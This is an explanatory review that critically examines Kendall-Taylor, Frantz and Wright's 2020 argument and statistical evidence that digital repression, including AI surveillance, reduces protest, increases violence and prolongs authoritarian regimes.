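# Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright on digital repression and the survival of authoritarian regimes

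## What did Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argue?

In early 2020 the political scientists Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argued that digital repression helps dictatorships last. Digital repression is the use of the internet, social media and artificial intelligence (AI) to repress citizens and keep political control. It ranges from crude measures, such as switching off a country's internet, to disinformation and AI surveillance that picks out likely dissidents. Democracies practice it too, though on average less than dictatorships do. The three made their case for general readers in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), an essay in the magazine Foreign Affairs. The statistics are in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), a working paper from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which collects experts' ratings of the world's political systems.

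Andrea Kendall-Taylor directs the Transatlantic Security Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Erica Frantz studies authoritarian politics at Michigan State University. Joseph Wright is a professor of political science at Pennsylvania State University. He and Frantz helped build the data set of autocratic regimes that both texts rely on.

They define an authoritarian regime as a ruling group together with its rules for choosing leaders, so it can outlast any one leader. ("Autocracy" and "dictatorship" mean the same thing here.) The data set dates Cambodia's regime from 1979, for instance, although Hun Sen became prime minister only in 1985. Regime durability is how long such a regime stays in power. Dictators have traditionally prolonged it through repression, which raises the penalty for disloyalty, and co-optation, which wins loyalty with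 jobs, services and other benefits. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright think digital tools improve both.

### Protest in place of the coup

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argue that dictatorships are learning to use digital technology to prolong their rule, after it first helped destabilize some of them. Many analysts once expected the internet to weaken dictators, because it gave citizens information and an easy way to organize. That optimism peaked in the early 2010s, when social media helped protesters bring down four of the world's longest-ruling dictators, in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright compare this with the period after the Cold War, when many dictatorships adopted elections and other democratic institutions. These institutions destabilized some regimes at first, but the survivors learned to use them to stay in power.

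Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argue that the threat authoritarian regimes are adapting to is mass protest. Between 1946 and 2000, 198 authoritarian regimes fell, about a third of them to coups and 16 percent to protests. Between 2001 and 2017, 44 fell, only about 9 percent of them to coups and 23 percent, or ten regimes, to protests.

Converted into counts, these figures look a little different. Sixteen percent of 198 is about 32 regimes in 55 years, or just under six per decade. Ten regimes in 17 years is almost exactly the same pace. Coups, meanwhile, dropped from roughly twelve per decade to two or three. So protest gained its larger share mainly because coups became rare, and not because crowds were toppling dictators more often. (The risk to each dictatorship may still have risen, since the number of dictatorships changed over the period.)

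Elections are a bigger problem for the claim that protest is now the main threat. In the working paper, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright call protests "tied with elections" as the most common way for a dictatorship to end, but in the essay they count 19 regimes lost through elections and ten through protest. They answer that many of the elections followed mass protest campaigns, and they name Guinea in 2010, Egypt in 2012 and Mali in 2013. Counting those three as protest cases would leave 16 elections and 13 protests, and it would take five such changes to put protest ahead. Whether to reclassify them depends on whether one thinks the regime ended because protesters forced a vote or because of how people voted.

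A third figure appears to be a mistake. Both texts give 60 percent as the share of dictatorships that faced at least one antigovernment protest of 50 or more people between 2000 and 2017. According to the working paper's own appendix, 94 percent of regimes faced a protest at some point between 2001 and 2017, and protests occurred in 58 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year). The 60 percent is probably a yearly rate mistakenly applied to regimes. The correction helps Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's case, since it means that almost no dictatorship escapes protest.

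Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright argue that when rulers mostly feared coups, they overpaid their security services or rotated elites so that no rival could build a power base. Now that rulers mostly fear mass protest, they restrict civil liberties and turn to digital tools. Those tools lower the risk of protest, and regimes that face less protest should last longer. The researchers' tests give fair support to the link between digital repression and less protest, but much weaker support to the link with regime survival. In the essay, however, they state without qualification that digital autocracies "have grown far more durable."

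### How the tools are supposed to work

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright describe six main mechanisms across the two texts. Censorship and internet shutdowns make it harder for people to coordinate. AI can sift images and text on a scale that human censors could not manage, and if people protest anyway, the government can cut internet access, as Iran's did nationwide during the protests of November 2019.

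Surveillance helps a regime identify opponents, ideally before they act. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government had detained more than a million Uighurs, gates with facial recognition software surrounded city neighborhoods, and the software determined who could pass and whom the authorities would detain. Such surveillance lets a regime target its repression precisely. Indiscriminate repression can provoke a backlash, so a ruler does better to repress only the people he has reason to fear.

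A dictator also has reason to fear insiders, who can defect or stage coups. Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption on Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter, because the complaints help Beijing identify officials who are performing badly. If this monitoring works, it protects the regime from its own elite more than from protesters, so a test that measures only protest would not detect the benefit.

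Dictators struggle to learn what ordinary people think, because frightened people keep their views to themselves. Some local Chinese officials therefore run online polls and consultation sites. The political scientist Rory Truex found that such sites improved the Communist Party's image among less educated citizens, so a regime can collect opinions and look responsive without reform.

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright use Russia as their example of shaping information. The Kremlin floods the internet with favorable stories and competing versions of events, which distracts readers from bad news and leaves them unsure what to believe. The authors predicted in 2020 that deepfakes (forged audio, video or images) and messages tailored to individuals would strengthen this kind of manipulation.

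Their example of targeted rewards and penalties is China's social credit system, and it has not held up well. They write that the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to analyze tax returns, bank statements, purchases, and criminal and medical records, and compiles "social credit scores" from them. A good score brings perks such as discounted energy bills and fewer audits, while people deemed "untrustworthy" can lose access to deposit-free apartment rentals, or to planes and trains. They did call the system nascent, but China has no single national score for its citizens. It has various blacklists (the best known covers people who defy court judgments), records of companies' compliance with regulations, and local pilot schemes. The travel bans are real, but they mostly result from the court blacklist rather than an AI assessment of someone's loyalty.

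There is better evidence for a different link between surveillance and co-optation. According to the literature review in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, Xu Xu found in 2020 that more digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression, which lowers the dictator's costs of co-optation. Xu's finding is that dictators can spend less on rewards, whereas Kendall-Taylor and her co-authors had in mind distributing them more precisely.

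In a more recent review of research on digital authoritarianism, Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) sort the practices by whether their purpose is to manufacture support, reduce threats or prevent opposition. Under prevention they list both mass surveillance and deterrence through public awareness of it. The essay opens with the same idea, that citizens who assume the state reads their messages change their behavior without a visit from the police.

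Four of the six examples above come from China. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright concede in the working paper that China's capacity is unique for now, but argue that its methods probably foreshadow what other autocracies will do.

### The Stasi comparison

That forecast depends on other dictators being able to get the tools. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright illustrate this with the Stasi, East Germany's security service, which by 1989 had almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million people. Both texts also give a ratio of one spy for every 66 citizens, which is inconsistent with those figures because it implies about 240,000 spies, fewer than half the lowest estimate for informants alone. The total depends heavily on who counts as an informant. On any of these counts, watching a society without digital tools took a vast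 workforce that the regime had to recruit, train and keep loyal. Few dictatorships have managed that. By the essay's figures, North Korea has one security agent or informant for every 40 citizens, while Saddam Hussein's Iraq had one for every 5,090 and Hissène Habré's Chad had one for every 10,000.

Software reduces the number of people a dictatorship must pay to carry out surveillance. A government can buy a system from abroad and train a small group of officials to run it, often with help from China, instead of spending decades building a secret police force. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had deployed its surveillance technology in over a dozen authoritarian regimes. Reports surfaced in 2019 that Uganda's government was using it to hack political opponents' accounts. Israeli and Italian firms had also sold surveillance software to Uganda's government.

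Uganda is also an example of these tools' limits, according to Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In a USIP interview, *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021), he said the tools have a more limited effect in Uganda and Bangladesh because the state lacks disciplined security forces and trained people who can interpret the information and act on it. If he is right, a government can buy the technology to collect data and still lack the organization needed to use that data to make arrests.

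The working paper's data partly support the same conclusion. Eritrea and Tajikistan show more digital repression than their technical capacity would predict, which the authors attribute to such regimes' reliance on blunt methods like shutting down the internet. A weak state can certainly repress digitally, but it is less clear that it can do so with the precision that much of the argument depends on. Technical backwardness may even make censorship easier, since Solis and Patterson report, in *In backsliding democracies, governments emulate Russian and Chinese digital censorship tactics*, that governments find widespread censorship harder to impose once a country's internet infrastructure is more developed.

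### The claim about fragile democracies

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also argue that the number of autocracies in the world will grow if autocracies last longer while some democracies keep backsliding (losing their democratic checks and freedoms). They cite ratings by Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, in which seven countries slipped from "free" to "partly free" between 2013 and 2018 and three moved the other way. Those counts show a modest decline and do not involve technology. For the link to technology, the essay cites the three writers' own empirical research, which associates digital tools with a higher risk of backsliding in fragile democracies.

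The working paper compares average levels of digital repression in democracies and dictatorships, but it tests the consequences only in dictatorships. Three years later, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor were more careful in a chapter of *Digital Repression* (2023), edited by Ogden and Hagen. They wrote that less is known about democracies and that there are "indicators" that digital repression "may be facilitating" backsliding where democracy is already fragile. They cite their 2021 literature review for the US Agency for International Development (USAID), "Digitized Autocracy," on other matters, such as which governments use which tools, but not for this claim. Neither the essay nor the chapter cites an analysis supporting the claim that readers could check.

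The claim still has a plausible mechanism. Many surveillance tools are dual use. A government may buy cameras to fight crime, and the chapter cites work by Sheena Greitens showing that high crime rates help explain which countries adopt Chinese systems. A later government can turn the same cameras on its opponents, and in a weak democracy the courts and watchdogs may not stop it. The claim is therefore reasonable as a warning, but these texts present no statistical evidence for it.

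### What the authors wanted done

Their proposals, several of them taken from a CNAS report of December 2019, are mostly addressed to the US government. They argue that Congress should restrict exports of hardware with AI that identifies people by face, voice or gait, and should consider barring Americans from investing in companies that build AI tools for repression, such as the Chinese firm SenseTime. They also want the government to sanction businesses that supply surveillance technology to abusive regimes, and to use the Global Magnitsky Act, a law for punishing foreign human rights abusers, against Chinese officials responsible for Xinjiang. Finally, they recommend helping fragile democracies with surveillance law and supporting watchdog groups there.

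In the companion article *Digital Authoritarianism*, Barma, Durbin and Kendall-Taylor (2020) also suggested a global agreement on surveillance technology modeled on arms control. They read the research as showing that sanctions can deter future abuses but do less to end current ones.

The United States acted on several of these points. In July 2020 the Treasury used the Magnitsky Act to sanction Chen Quanguo, then the party chief in Xinjiang. In December 2021 it put SenseTime on a list of Chinese companies whose securities Americans may not buy, and since January 2025 a broader rule has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI systems, including those meant for mass surveillance. The Commerce Department was slower to act on biometric exports, proposing a license requirement for certain facial recognition systems in July 2024.

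Feldstein doubts that export controls can achieve much by themselves. In his chapter of Ogden and Hagen's collection, he argues that governments can hardly stop a general-use technology from spreading once companies are selling it, and that a regime's reasons for wanting the tools matter as much as the supply. Companies based in Europe, Israel and the United States sell far more spyware than Chinese companies do. His objection is strongest against controls on ordinary cameras and software, and weaker against the essay's proposals for surveillance law and watchdogs, which apply to buyers.

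USAID requested $70 million over two years for an Advancing Digital Democracy initiative aimed at buyers of the technology. 3ie (2023), an organization that reviews evaluations of development programs, searched six collections of studies and found none that measured whether policies of this kind work, though the collections weren't assembled with technology in mind. In the same brief, its analysts cited the working paper to say that digitally repressive governments "remain in power longer," without mentioning how weak that result was. The US government dismantled USAID in 2025.

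## Does digital repression reduce protest and increase violence?

In the working paper, Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that step up digital repression tend to face less protest the following year, and to commit more torture and political killing. The link to less protest is fairly consistent, but its size is very uncertain. The violence result is harder to trust because, in the main comparison, the measures of digital repression and violence both come from experts' judgments.

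### How the authors measured digital repression

The measure comes from the Digital Society Project, a branch of V-Dem in which country experts rate how governments behave online. Frantz and colleagues used six of its ratings. Four concern social media: how much political content the government censors, how thoroughly it monitors political posts, how often it shuts platforms down, and how many people use state-controlled platforms. The other two cover how often the government blocks political websites and how often it cuts internet access altogether. None of the six covers cameras or facial recognition, so the tests miss much of the AI surveillance the essay describes.

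Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright put the ratings on a common scale and combined them into one index of digital repression. Its reliability is 0.943 on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when the components rise and fall together. The average dictatorship scores 0.79 and the average democracy −0.51. A separate index of digital capacity, with a reliability of 0.818, combines four ratings of a government's technical ability to filter, shut down, regulate and secure the internet, whether or not it does so. They hold capacity constant in their tests so that the results don't simply reflect differences in technical ability.

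The index's high reliability means that its six ratings agree with one another, but that could also happen if an expert who considers a government repressive rates it high on everything. A single index also can't separate monitoring from shutdowns, which work quite differently.

The index agrees only weakly with outside data. Its correlations with two datasets of internet shutdowns are 0.20 and 0.25 (1 would be perfect agreement), and its correlation with political filtering scores from the OpenNet Initiative, a research project on censorship, is 0.17. Frantz and colleagues reply that the shutdown datasets count many local events, such as those in Kashmir, whereas V-Dem's experts rate national conditions.

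This is plausible for India, which has ordered more shutdowns than any other country, according to Miner's *Strategic disruptions* (2025). But India is a democracy, so it isn't in the protest and violence tests. Local events also can't explain the weak match with the OpenNet scores, which rate how much a government filters and don't count events. The outside sources also correlate weakly with each other (0.24 at most), so the errors may lie in them as much as in the index.

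Some individual scores also look odd. Belarus has one of the lower averages of any dictatorship, below Namibia and Tanzania, although Freedom House rated its internet "not free" for most of the 2010s. Feldstein (2025), *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, now provides a longer index to compare with this one.

### The protest test

The protest data come from the Mass Mobilization Project, which records antigovernment protests of 50 or more people. Frantz and colleagues combined them with the index for 88 regimes between 2001 and 2017, which gave 960 regime-years. They examined whether a regime faced any protest in a given year and how many it faced. Because a few countries have very many protests, they compressed the count by adding one, taking the logarithm, and then taking the square root.

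They matched each year's protests with the previous year's digital repression because protests can themselves change the level of repression. After protesters overthrew Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in 2011, for example, experts rated Tunisia's digital repression much lower for that year. A same-year comparison would pair low repression with high protest, even though the protest came first.

The result also depends on which cases one compares. A pooled estimate uses differences between regimes as well as changes over time, so it partly compares North Korea with Mozambique, which differ in many other ways that affect protest. A within-regime estimate compares each regime only with itself in other years. This controls for a country's fixed features, such as its geography or colonial history, but not for things that change, such as the economy.

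Frantz and colleagues rely mainly on within-regime estimates. In simplified form, their model is:

chance of protest = a + b × (digital repression last year) + c × (the regime's average digital repression) + controls

The model holds the regime's average constant, so b reflects only years when a regime was more or less repressive than its own average. The controls include digital capacity, population, people's use of online media and the time since the last protest.

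A one-unit rise in the index is associated with a fall of 4 to 6 percentage points in the yearly chance of protest, from a base of 58 percent. It is also associated with a fall of 6 to 10 percent in the compressed count, which is not the same as a 6 to 10 percent fall in the number of protests. For a regime at the sample average, the estimate is equivalent to a drop from about one protest a year to three-quarters of one.

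The authors tried several other statistical models. The table gives the results for whether any protest occurred. A p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real link, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Model | Comparison | Estimate for a one-unit rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel least squares (main result) | Within regimes | −0.05, or 5 points | Below 0.05 |
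| Ordinary linear model | Pooled | −0.13, or 13 points | Below 0.05 |
| Two-way fixed effects | Within regimes | −0.35, or 35 points | Below 0.05 |
| Correlated random effects probit | Within regimes | −1.14 (different scale) | 0.053 |
| Conditional logit | Within regimes | −1.70 (different scale) | 0.080 |

Every estimate is negative, and p-values of 0.053 and 0.049 are barely different. The bigger problem is that the estimates vary widely in size. The two-way fixed effects model, which controls for fixed differences between regimes and for shocks that hit all of them in the same year, gives an effect seven times the main estimate, with a range of uncertainty from about 1 to 68 points. The kernel method shrinks its estimates to avoid fitting noise, which probably explains part of the gap. In their appendix, Frantz and colleagues suggest that the true effect may lie between 10 and 30 points,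 a range that excludes their main estimate.

One reason for the uncertainty is that most dictatorships didn't change their digital repression much in these years. Only 18.5 percent of the index's variation occurs within regimes. If that figure is a share of the variance, a typical change within a regime is about a third of a unit, and few regimes made a change as drastic as a one-unit rise. A typical change would then lower the chance of protest by about 2 percentage points on the main estimate, or 12 on the two-way estimate.

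### Cambodia and other explanations

Frantz and colleagues use Cambodia as their example. Before the July 2013 election, Hun Sen's government kept the opposition off traditional media, so the opposition organized online. Thousands of people protested against the fraudulent result, and garment workers and tuk-tuk drivers joined them. The government responded with force, temporarily blocked Facebook in August 2013 and closed internet cafés in Siem Reap province that December. It created a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet in late 2014 and gave itself new powers over telecommunications firms in late 2015. Protests peaked at 36 in 2014 and fell to one by 2017.

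The timing fits poorly with the idea that digital repression weakened the protests. The authors themselves say the movement was fading by July 2014, before either the Cyber War Team or the telecommunications law existed. Only the Facebook block and the café closures came early enough to have contributed, and protests peaked the year after them.

Other events probably mattered more. In January 2014 security forces shot dead at least four people during a garment workers' strike in Phnom Penh, and the government then banned public gatherings. That July the opposition agreed to end its boycott of parliament, which removed a main reason to demonstrate. In 2017 the government arrested the opposition leader Kem Sokha, and the Supreme Court dissolved his party.

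A within-regime estimate can't easily separate the effect of digital repression from the effects of physical repression and compliant courts when a government uses all of them at once. Frantz and colleagues tried to address this by adding 20 other factors to the two-way model, one at a time. The protest result held up in 18 cases, including when they added physical violence, but lost significance when they added trade or judicial independence. The judicial exception is awkward because governments can also use courts for repression, as in Cambodia, where a compliant court dissolved the main opposition party.

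Digital repression may also hide protests without preventing them. The Mass Mobilization data come from news reports, as Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023) explain in *Modelling temporal dynamics*. If a government cuts the internet in a provincial town, reporters may never hear that 60 people gathered there, and the data will show a fall in protest that did not happen.

Using the same protest data for 1990 to 2020, Kuznetsova and Tolbert found that internet censorship in non-democracies made little practical difference to how much wider internet access increases protest. They suggest that protesters may get around censorship with tools such as virtual private networks, which disguise a user's connection. They studied a different relationship from the working paper, and their measure covers blocking, cyberattacks and shutdowns but not monitoring, so their finding doesn't directly contradict it.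 But it suggests that if digital repression reduces protest, monitoring may account for more of the reduction than blocking.

Xu (2022) provides direct evidence that monitoring deters people. In his experiments, digital surveillance discouraged political participation, and he supported this finding with a national survey in China and a natural experiment based on the 2015 Tianjin explosion. This evidence makes the link between digital repression and reduced protest more believable than the cross-country statistics do alone, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect in the average dictatorship.

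### The violence test

Digital repression could plausibly either reduce violence or increase it. Under the substitute hypothesis, it stops people from organizing, so a ruler has less need for beatings and killings. Under the complement hypothesis, it helps the police find the most dangerous opponents, and the ruler uses more targeted violence because it is less likely to provoke a backlash.

Frantz and colleagues measured high-intensity repression (open state violence) with V-Dem's physical violence index, which combines experts' ratings of torture and political killing. A country's level of violence in one year closely resembles its level the year before, which can produce misleading correlations, so they tested whether year-to-year increases in digital repression coincided with increases in violence. They did in all five versions of the test, including those that left out civil wars and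 the years when regimes collapsed. Frantz and colleagues concluded that digital repression complements violence.

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also concluded that digital repression makes violence more precise. Their test can't show this, because the index measures the amount of torture and killing, not whom the state targets. Their example is Egypt, where hackers working for the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and the authorities arrested at least 33 opposition figures. But the violence index does not include arrests, even though the researchers describe their result as an increase in "torture and imprisonment."

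To find out which came first, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright used Granger tests, which check whether last year's change in one thing helps predict this year's change in another. Rises in digital repression predicted later rises in violence in all four models. The researchers report no significant prediction in the other direction, but most of the reverse estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real effect. One is printed as 0.029 with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.003, which would be highly significant, so either the table contains a misprint or the relationship runs both ways. Even a clear result would show only that one change tends to precede the other.

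The link could be inflated because both measures are expert ratings. If a government crushes an uprising, an expert who follows the news may rate it as more repressive in every category that year, including categories the expert knows little about. The two ratings would then rise together even if nothing had changed online. Comparing yearly changes doesn't solve this, because the same news affects both ratings at once. The lagged tests help only partly. V-Dem released the first digital ratings in 2019, so experts were judging the early 2000s in retrospect and could easily have misremembered which year something happened.

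Frantz and colleagues repeated the test with measures of violence from outside V-Dem. Two draw on reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, and another, by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, combines many human rights sources. The link was positive and significant with every measure, so it is not just a product of how V-Dem's experts rate violence. But its size varied widely, and those experts may well read the same State Department and Amnesty reports.

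A more basic difficulty is that the whole test depends on yearly changes in violence within dictatorships, and two respected sources show little agreement on when violence rose. Yearly changes in V-Dem's violence index and in Fariss's measure correlate at only 0.05.

### Evidence from Syria, China and older dictatorships

Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, measured how precisely the Syrian government targeted its violence. She used software to sort records of killings in the conflict into targeted and untargeted ones. The government's violence was more targeted where people had better internet access and more indiscriminate where access was limited. This is probably because a government that cuts off the internet also loses a source of information about its opponents.

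In a CPH Tech Policy Brief on her later book, Gohdes wrote that the Syrian government timed large shutdowns to coincide with violent offensives, and that Iran's shutdown of November 2019 helped cover up killings by its security forces. Shutdowns and violence may rise together because a government orders both for the same operation. Frantz and colleagues' index combines monitoring with shutdowns, so their result fits this explanation as well as their own, which is that police use data to find victims.

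China allows a cleaner comparison because the government introduced its Golden Shield surveillance system in different places at different times. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) compared changes in counties with and without the system. After the first phase, which built population databases and identity tracking, spending on police and courts rose 4 to 12 percent more in counties with the system. The second phase put networked street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts. Annual recorded political detentions per county rose by about 0.1 more there than elsewhere (the average was 0.13), but the gap had closed by 2017.

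This is better evidence of cause than the cross-country test, and it supports the idea that surveillance leads to more targeted repression. But it covers only detention, not torture or killing. Xu expects surveillance to reduce the need for violent crackdowns because the police can act before a protest starts, which is the substitute hypothesis, at least for the worst violence.

The long-run record also points that way. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that modern dictators rely less on terror and more on persuading citizens that they govern well. In their data on dictators who took power after 1945 and lasted at least five years, 62 percent of those who started in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share accused of torturing dissidents fell from 96 to 74 percent. There are exceptions,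 such as Syria's Bashar al-Assad, with nearly 1,500 estimated killings a year up to 2015. Guriev and Treisman mainly credit the spread of higher education, which makes crude repression less effective, and treat surveillance technology as one of several lesser influences.

Guriev and Treisman's findings and those of Frantz and colleagues can both be right. Guriev and Treisman compare generations of dictators, while Frantz and colleagues compare one year with the next inside the same regime. A ruler may kill far fewer people than dictators did in the 1970s and still become more violent in the years when he tightens his control of the internet. In Frantz and colleagues' data, average violence in dictatorships fell slightly at first and rose slightly after 2013, while average digital repression rose slowly. The early decline in violence would be hard to explain if digital repression were the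 main influence on how violent these regimes are.

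## Do regimes that use more digital repression last longer?

Dictatorships with more digital repression have tended to last longer, but the evidence doesn't show that digital repression is the reason. In the working paper, Frantz and colleagues found a somewhat lower risk of collapse among the more digitally repressive regimes, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in most of their models. They found no clear change in a regime's risk of collapse when it increased its digital repression.

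Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright are far more confident in the essay, which is subtitled *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. They call digital autocracies "far more durable" than both the dictatorships that preceded the internet and today's less technically skilled ones. To support the first comparison, they report that the typical dictatorship ruled for around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has ruled for nearly 25 years since then. They base the second on a comparison of dictatorships that survived with dictatorships that fell.

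### From ten years to twenty-five

Neither text explains how the authors calculated the typical length of rule. They may have counted only regimes that had ended, or also included surviving regimes' years in power so far. Including surviving regimes gives a higher figure when dictatorships are older, even if they are no less likely to fall.

Suppose ten dictatorships take power in 1990 and no new ones appear. In 2000 each has ruled for ten years. By 2015 five have fallen, and the five that remain have each ruled for 25 years. The average age of the surviving regimes has risen from ten years to 25, although half the regimes collapsed and technology played no part.

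A chart in the working paper lists the start and end years of 89 regimes, which allows a rough check. The median for all 89 is 26 years, close to the essay's "nearly 25." The 36 that fell between 2000 and 2017 had lasted a median of ten and a half years, while those still in power at the end of 2017 had a median age of about 30. If the ten-year figure for the earlier period counts only regimes that had ended, it should be compared with the ten and a half years, and the increase almost disappears.

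Looking only at regimes that have ended is also imperfect, because it leaves out the most durable dictatorships. The yearly risk of collapse is a fairer measure. The regime data that Geddes, Wright and Frantz introduced in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014) cover 4,587 country-years of autocracy from 1946 to 2010. Roughly 630 of those are from after 2000. In the other 3,950 or so, 198 regimes collapsed, or 5 percent a year. The working paper's rate for 2001 to 2017 is 3.8 percent.

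Dictatorships probably became more durable, but by much less than the essay suggests. If a dictatorship faces the same risk of losing power every year, lowering that risk from 5 to 3.8 percent would lengthen its average duration from about 20 years to 26. The decline in coups is large enough to account for the whole reduction in risk, since the yearly risk of losing power to a coup fell from about 1.7 percent to 0.4 percent. Digital monitoring of officials may have prevented some coups, but coups were already becoming rarer before most governments had such tools.

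### Comparing survivors with fallen regimes

Of the 91 dictatorships that lasted more than a year, 37 fell between 2000 and 2017. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that the survivors had significantly higher digital repression on average, but this comparison doesn't adjust for anything else, including the survivors' other advantages. In the working paper's appendix, they show that survivors also had more digital capacity, and they warn that capacity probably confounds the comparison by affecting both digital repression and survival.

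Timing also distorts the comparison, because digital repression rose over the period and a regime that fell early has scores only for the early years. Nine of the 14 lowest-scoring regimes in the chart had fallen by 2005. The ruling parties of Mexico and Taiwan both lost power in 2000, before Facebook or Twitter existed, so their low scores reflect the date as well as the kind of government they ran.

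Most of the surviving regimes had proved durable before digital repression tools spread. Of the 52 regimes still in power at the end of 2017, 44 had taken power before 2000. This count includes Togo once, although the chart lists it twice.

### The survival tests

To deal with some of these problems, Frantz and colleagues tested whether a regime's digital repression in one year predicted its collapse in the next. They adjusted for digital capacity, people's use of online media, income per person, the regime's age and changes common to all regimes over time. They also adjusted for whether a high-ranking officer led the regime and whether an established party supported it.

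Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's data cover 929 regime-years from 82 regimes, with 35 collapses. (The main text gives 41, probably because that count includes cases with missing data.) Twenty-six led to democracy and the other nine to a new autocracy or a failed state. They didn't count the fall of the regimes in Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 as collapses, because a foreign power, the United States, removed them.

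The table shows the estimated effect of a one-unit rise in each index on the risk of collapse. A negative number means a lower risk. Standard errors are in brackets, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. Estimates from probit, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, are not in percentage points.

| Model | Comparison | Digital repression | Digital capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | Pooled | −0.17 (0.16) | −0.40* (0.16) |
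| Random effects probit | Pooled | −0.21 (0.24) | −0.49 (0.33) |
| Correlated random effects probit | Within regimes | +0.77 (0.82) | −3.39 (1.99) |
| Kernel least squares | Pooled | −1.2 points* (0.6) | −2.0 points* (0.7) |
| Kernel least squares | Within regimes | −0.4 points (0.4) | −0.9 points* (0.4) |

The pooled kernel estimate, which the main text rounds to 1.3 points, supports the essay's claim best. It would be a reduction of about a third in the average risk of collapse, which was 3.7 percent a year. But Frantz and colleagues mark the estimate as statistically significant in their table and then write that it isn't. Either could be correct, because the rounded figures are consistent with a p-value anywhere between about 0.02 and 0.06. None of the probit estimates for digital repression is significant, and one has the opposite sign, though Frantz and colleagues think that model fits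 the data too closely, given how few regimes collapsed. They conclude in the appendix that the results offer "little support" for the idea that digital repression stabilizes autocracies.

The within-regime kernel estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error runs from a risk about 1.2 points lower to one 0.4 points higher. Digital repression could therefore still have an effect nearly as large as the pooled estimate.

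These differences are easier to judge over a decade. If the yearly risk stays constant, the calculation is:

chance of surviving ten years = (1 − yearly risk)¹⁰

At the average annual risk of 3.7 percent, a regime has a 69 percent chance of lasting ten more years. Under the pooled estimate, the risk falls by 1.3 points to 2.4 percent, and the chance rises to 78 percent. Under the within-regime estimate, the risk is 3.3 percent and the chance is about 71 percent. A nine-point gain would matter to a dictator if digital repression caused it, but a two-point gain would be hard to notice. Even that smaller gain assumes a one-unit rise in digital repression, which few regimes made in these years.

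### Other reasons these regimes might survive

The pooled estimate may attribute to technology an effect that comes from the state's other strengths. China's government has a disciplined party, a large police force and plenty of money, which help it both stay in power and censor the internet. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for some of these advantages but not for the size or loyalty of the security forces. The factors they did adjust for mattered more than digital repression. In the pooled kernel model, the yearly risk of collapse was 3.5 points lower for regimes with an established party and 3.2 points higher for regimes led by a high-ranking officer.

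Digital capacity also predicts survival more consistently than digital repression does. Its estimate is negative in all five models and significant in three. The simplest explanation is that a government able to defend its networks and enforce its internet laws is probably competent in other ways. But a ruler might build filtering capacity to repress people, in which case holding capacity constant would hide part of the effect of digital repression. The test can't separate these possibilities.

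A regime's chances of survival may also affect how much digital repression it uses. A ruler who expects trouble may tighten control of the internet and fall anyway, which would make digital repression look useless. Or a secure ruler may be more willing to block a popular platform because complaints are less of a threat to him, which would make it look protective. Using the previous year's repression doesn't solve this, because a ruler may see the danger several years ahead.

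Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also added physical violence to the model, or how much citizens organize through social media. This made the estimate for digital repression slightly stronger but still not significant. When they looked only at transitions to democracy, the estimates were generally negative and again not significant.

### Would a larger sample help?

Frantz and colleagues reply, correctly, that 35 collapses are too few to reveal a consistent pattern. They also argue that if the sample were twice as large and the pattern held, the standard error of the pooled probit estimate would fall by about half and the result would become significant.

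The arithmetic is wrong, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Doubling the sample would cut the error from 0.159 to about 0.113, not to 0.080. The estimate would then be 1.5 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Reaching that threshold would take about 3.4 times as much data as the original sample, or roughly 120 collapses. About two dictatorships in the sample fell each year, so researchers would need almost 60 years of data. The argument does work for the pooled kernel estimate, which is already on the borderline.

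Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright also suggest that many of the pooled estimates would be significant in a sample running from 1990 to 2020. But the expert ratings begin in 2000, and in 1990 almost no government had a public internet to censor. A larger sample also wouldn't remove confounding. If strong states both repress online and survive for other reasons, more data would only make the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise. The authors acknowledge they can't rule out this kind of bias in the pooled results.

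### How the authors have described the result

In the essay, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that their own empirical analysis shows that the dictatorships that use digital repression most are "among the most durable". As evidence, they compare regimes that survived with those that fell. They don't mention that the difference between the two groups became small and uncertain once they adjusted for other factors.

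Part of the explanation may be that Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright wrote the essay before they finished the tests. CNAS (2020) posted the opening of the essay on February 6, while the working paper cites web pages that they consulted on February 24 and 25. By March, they described the survival finding as "relatively small and statistically insignificant" in the working paper's abstract, and wrote in the introduction that they couldn't establish whether the relationship was causal.

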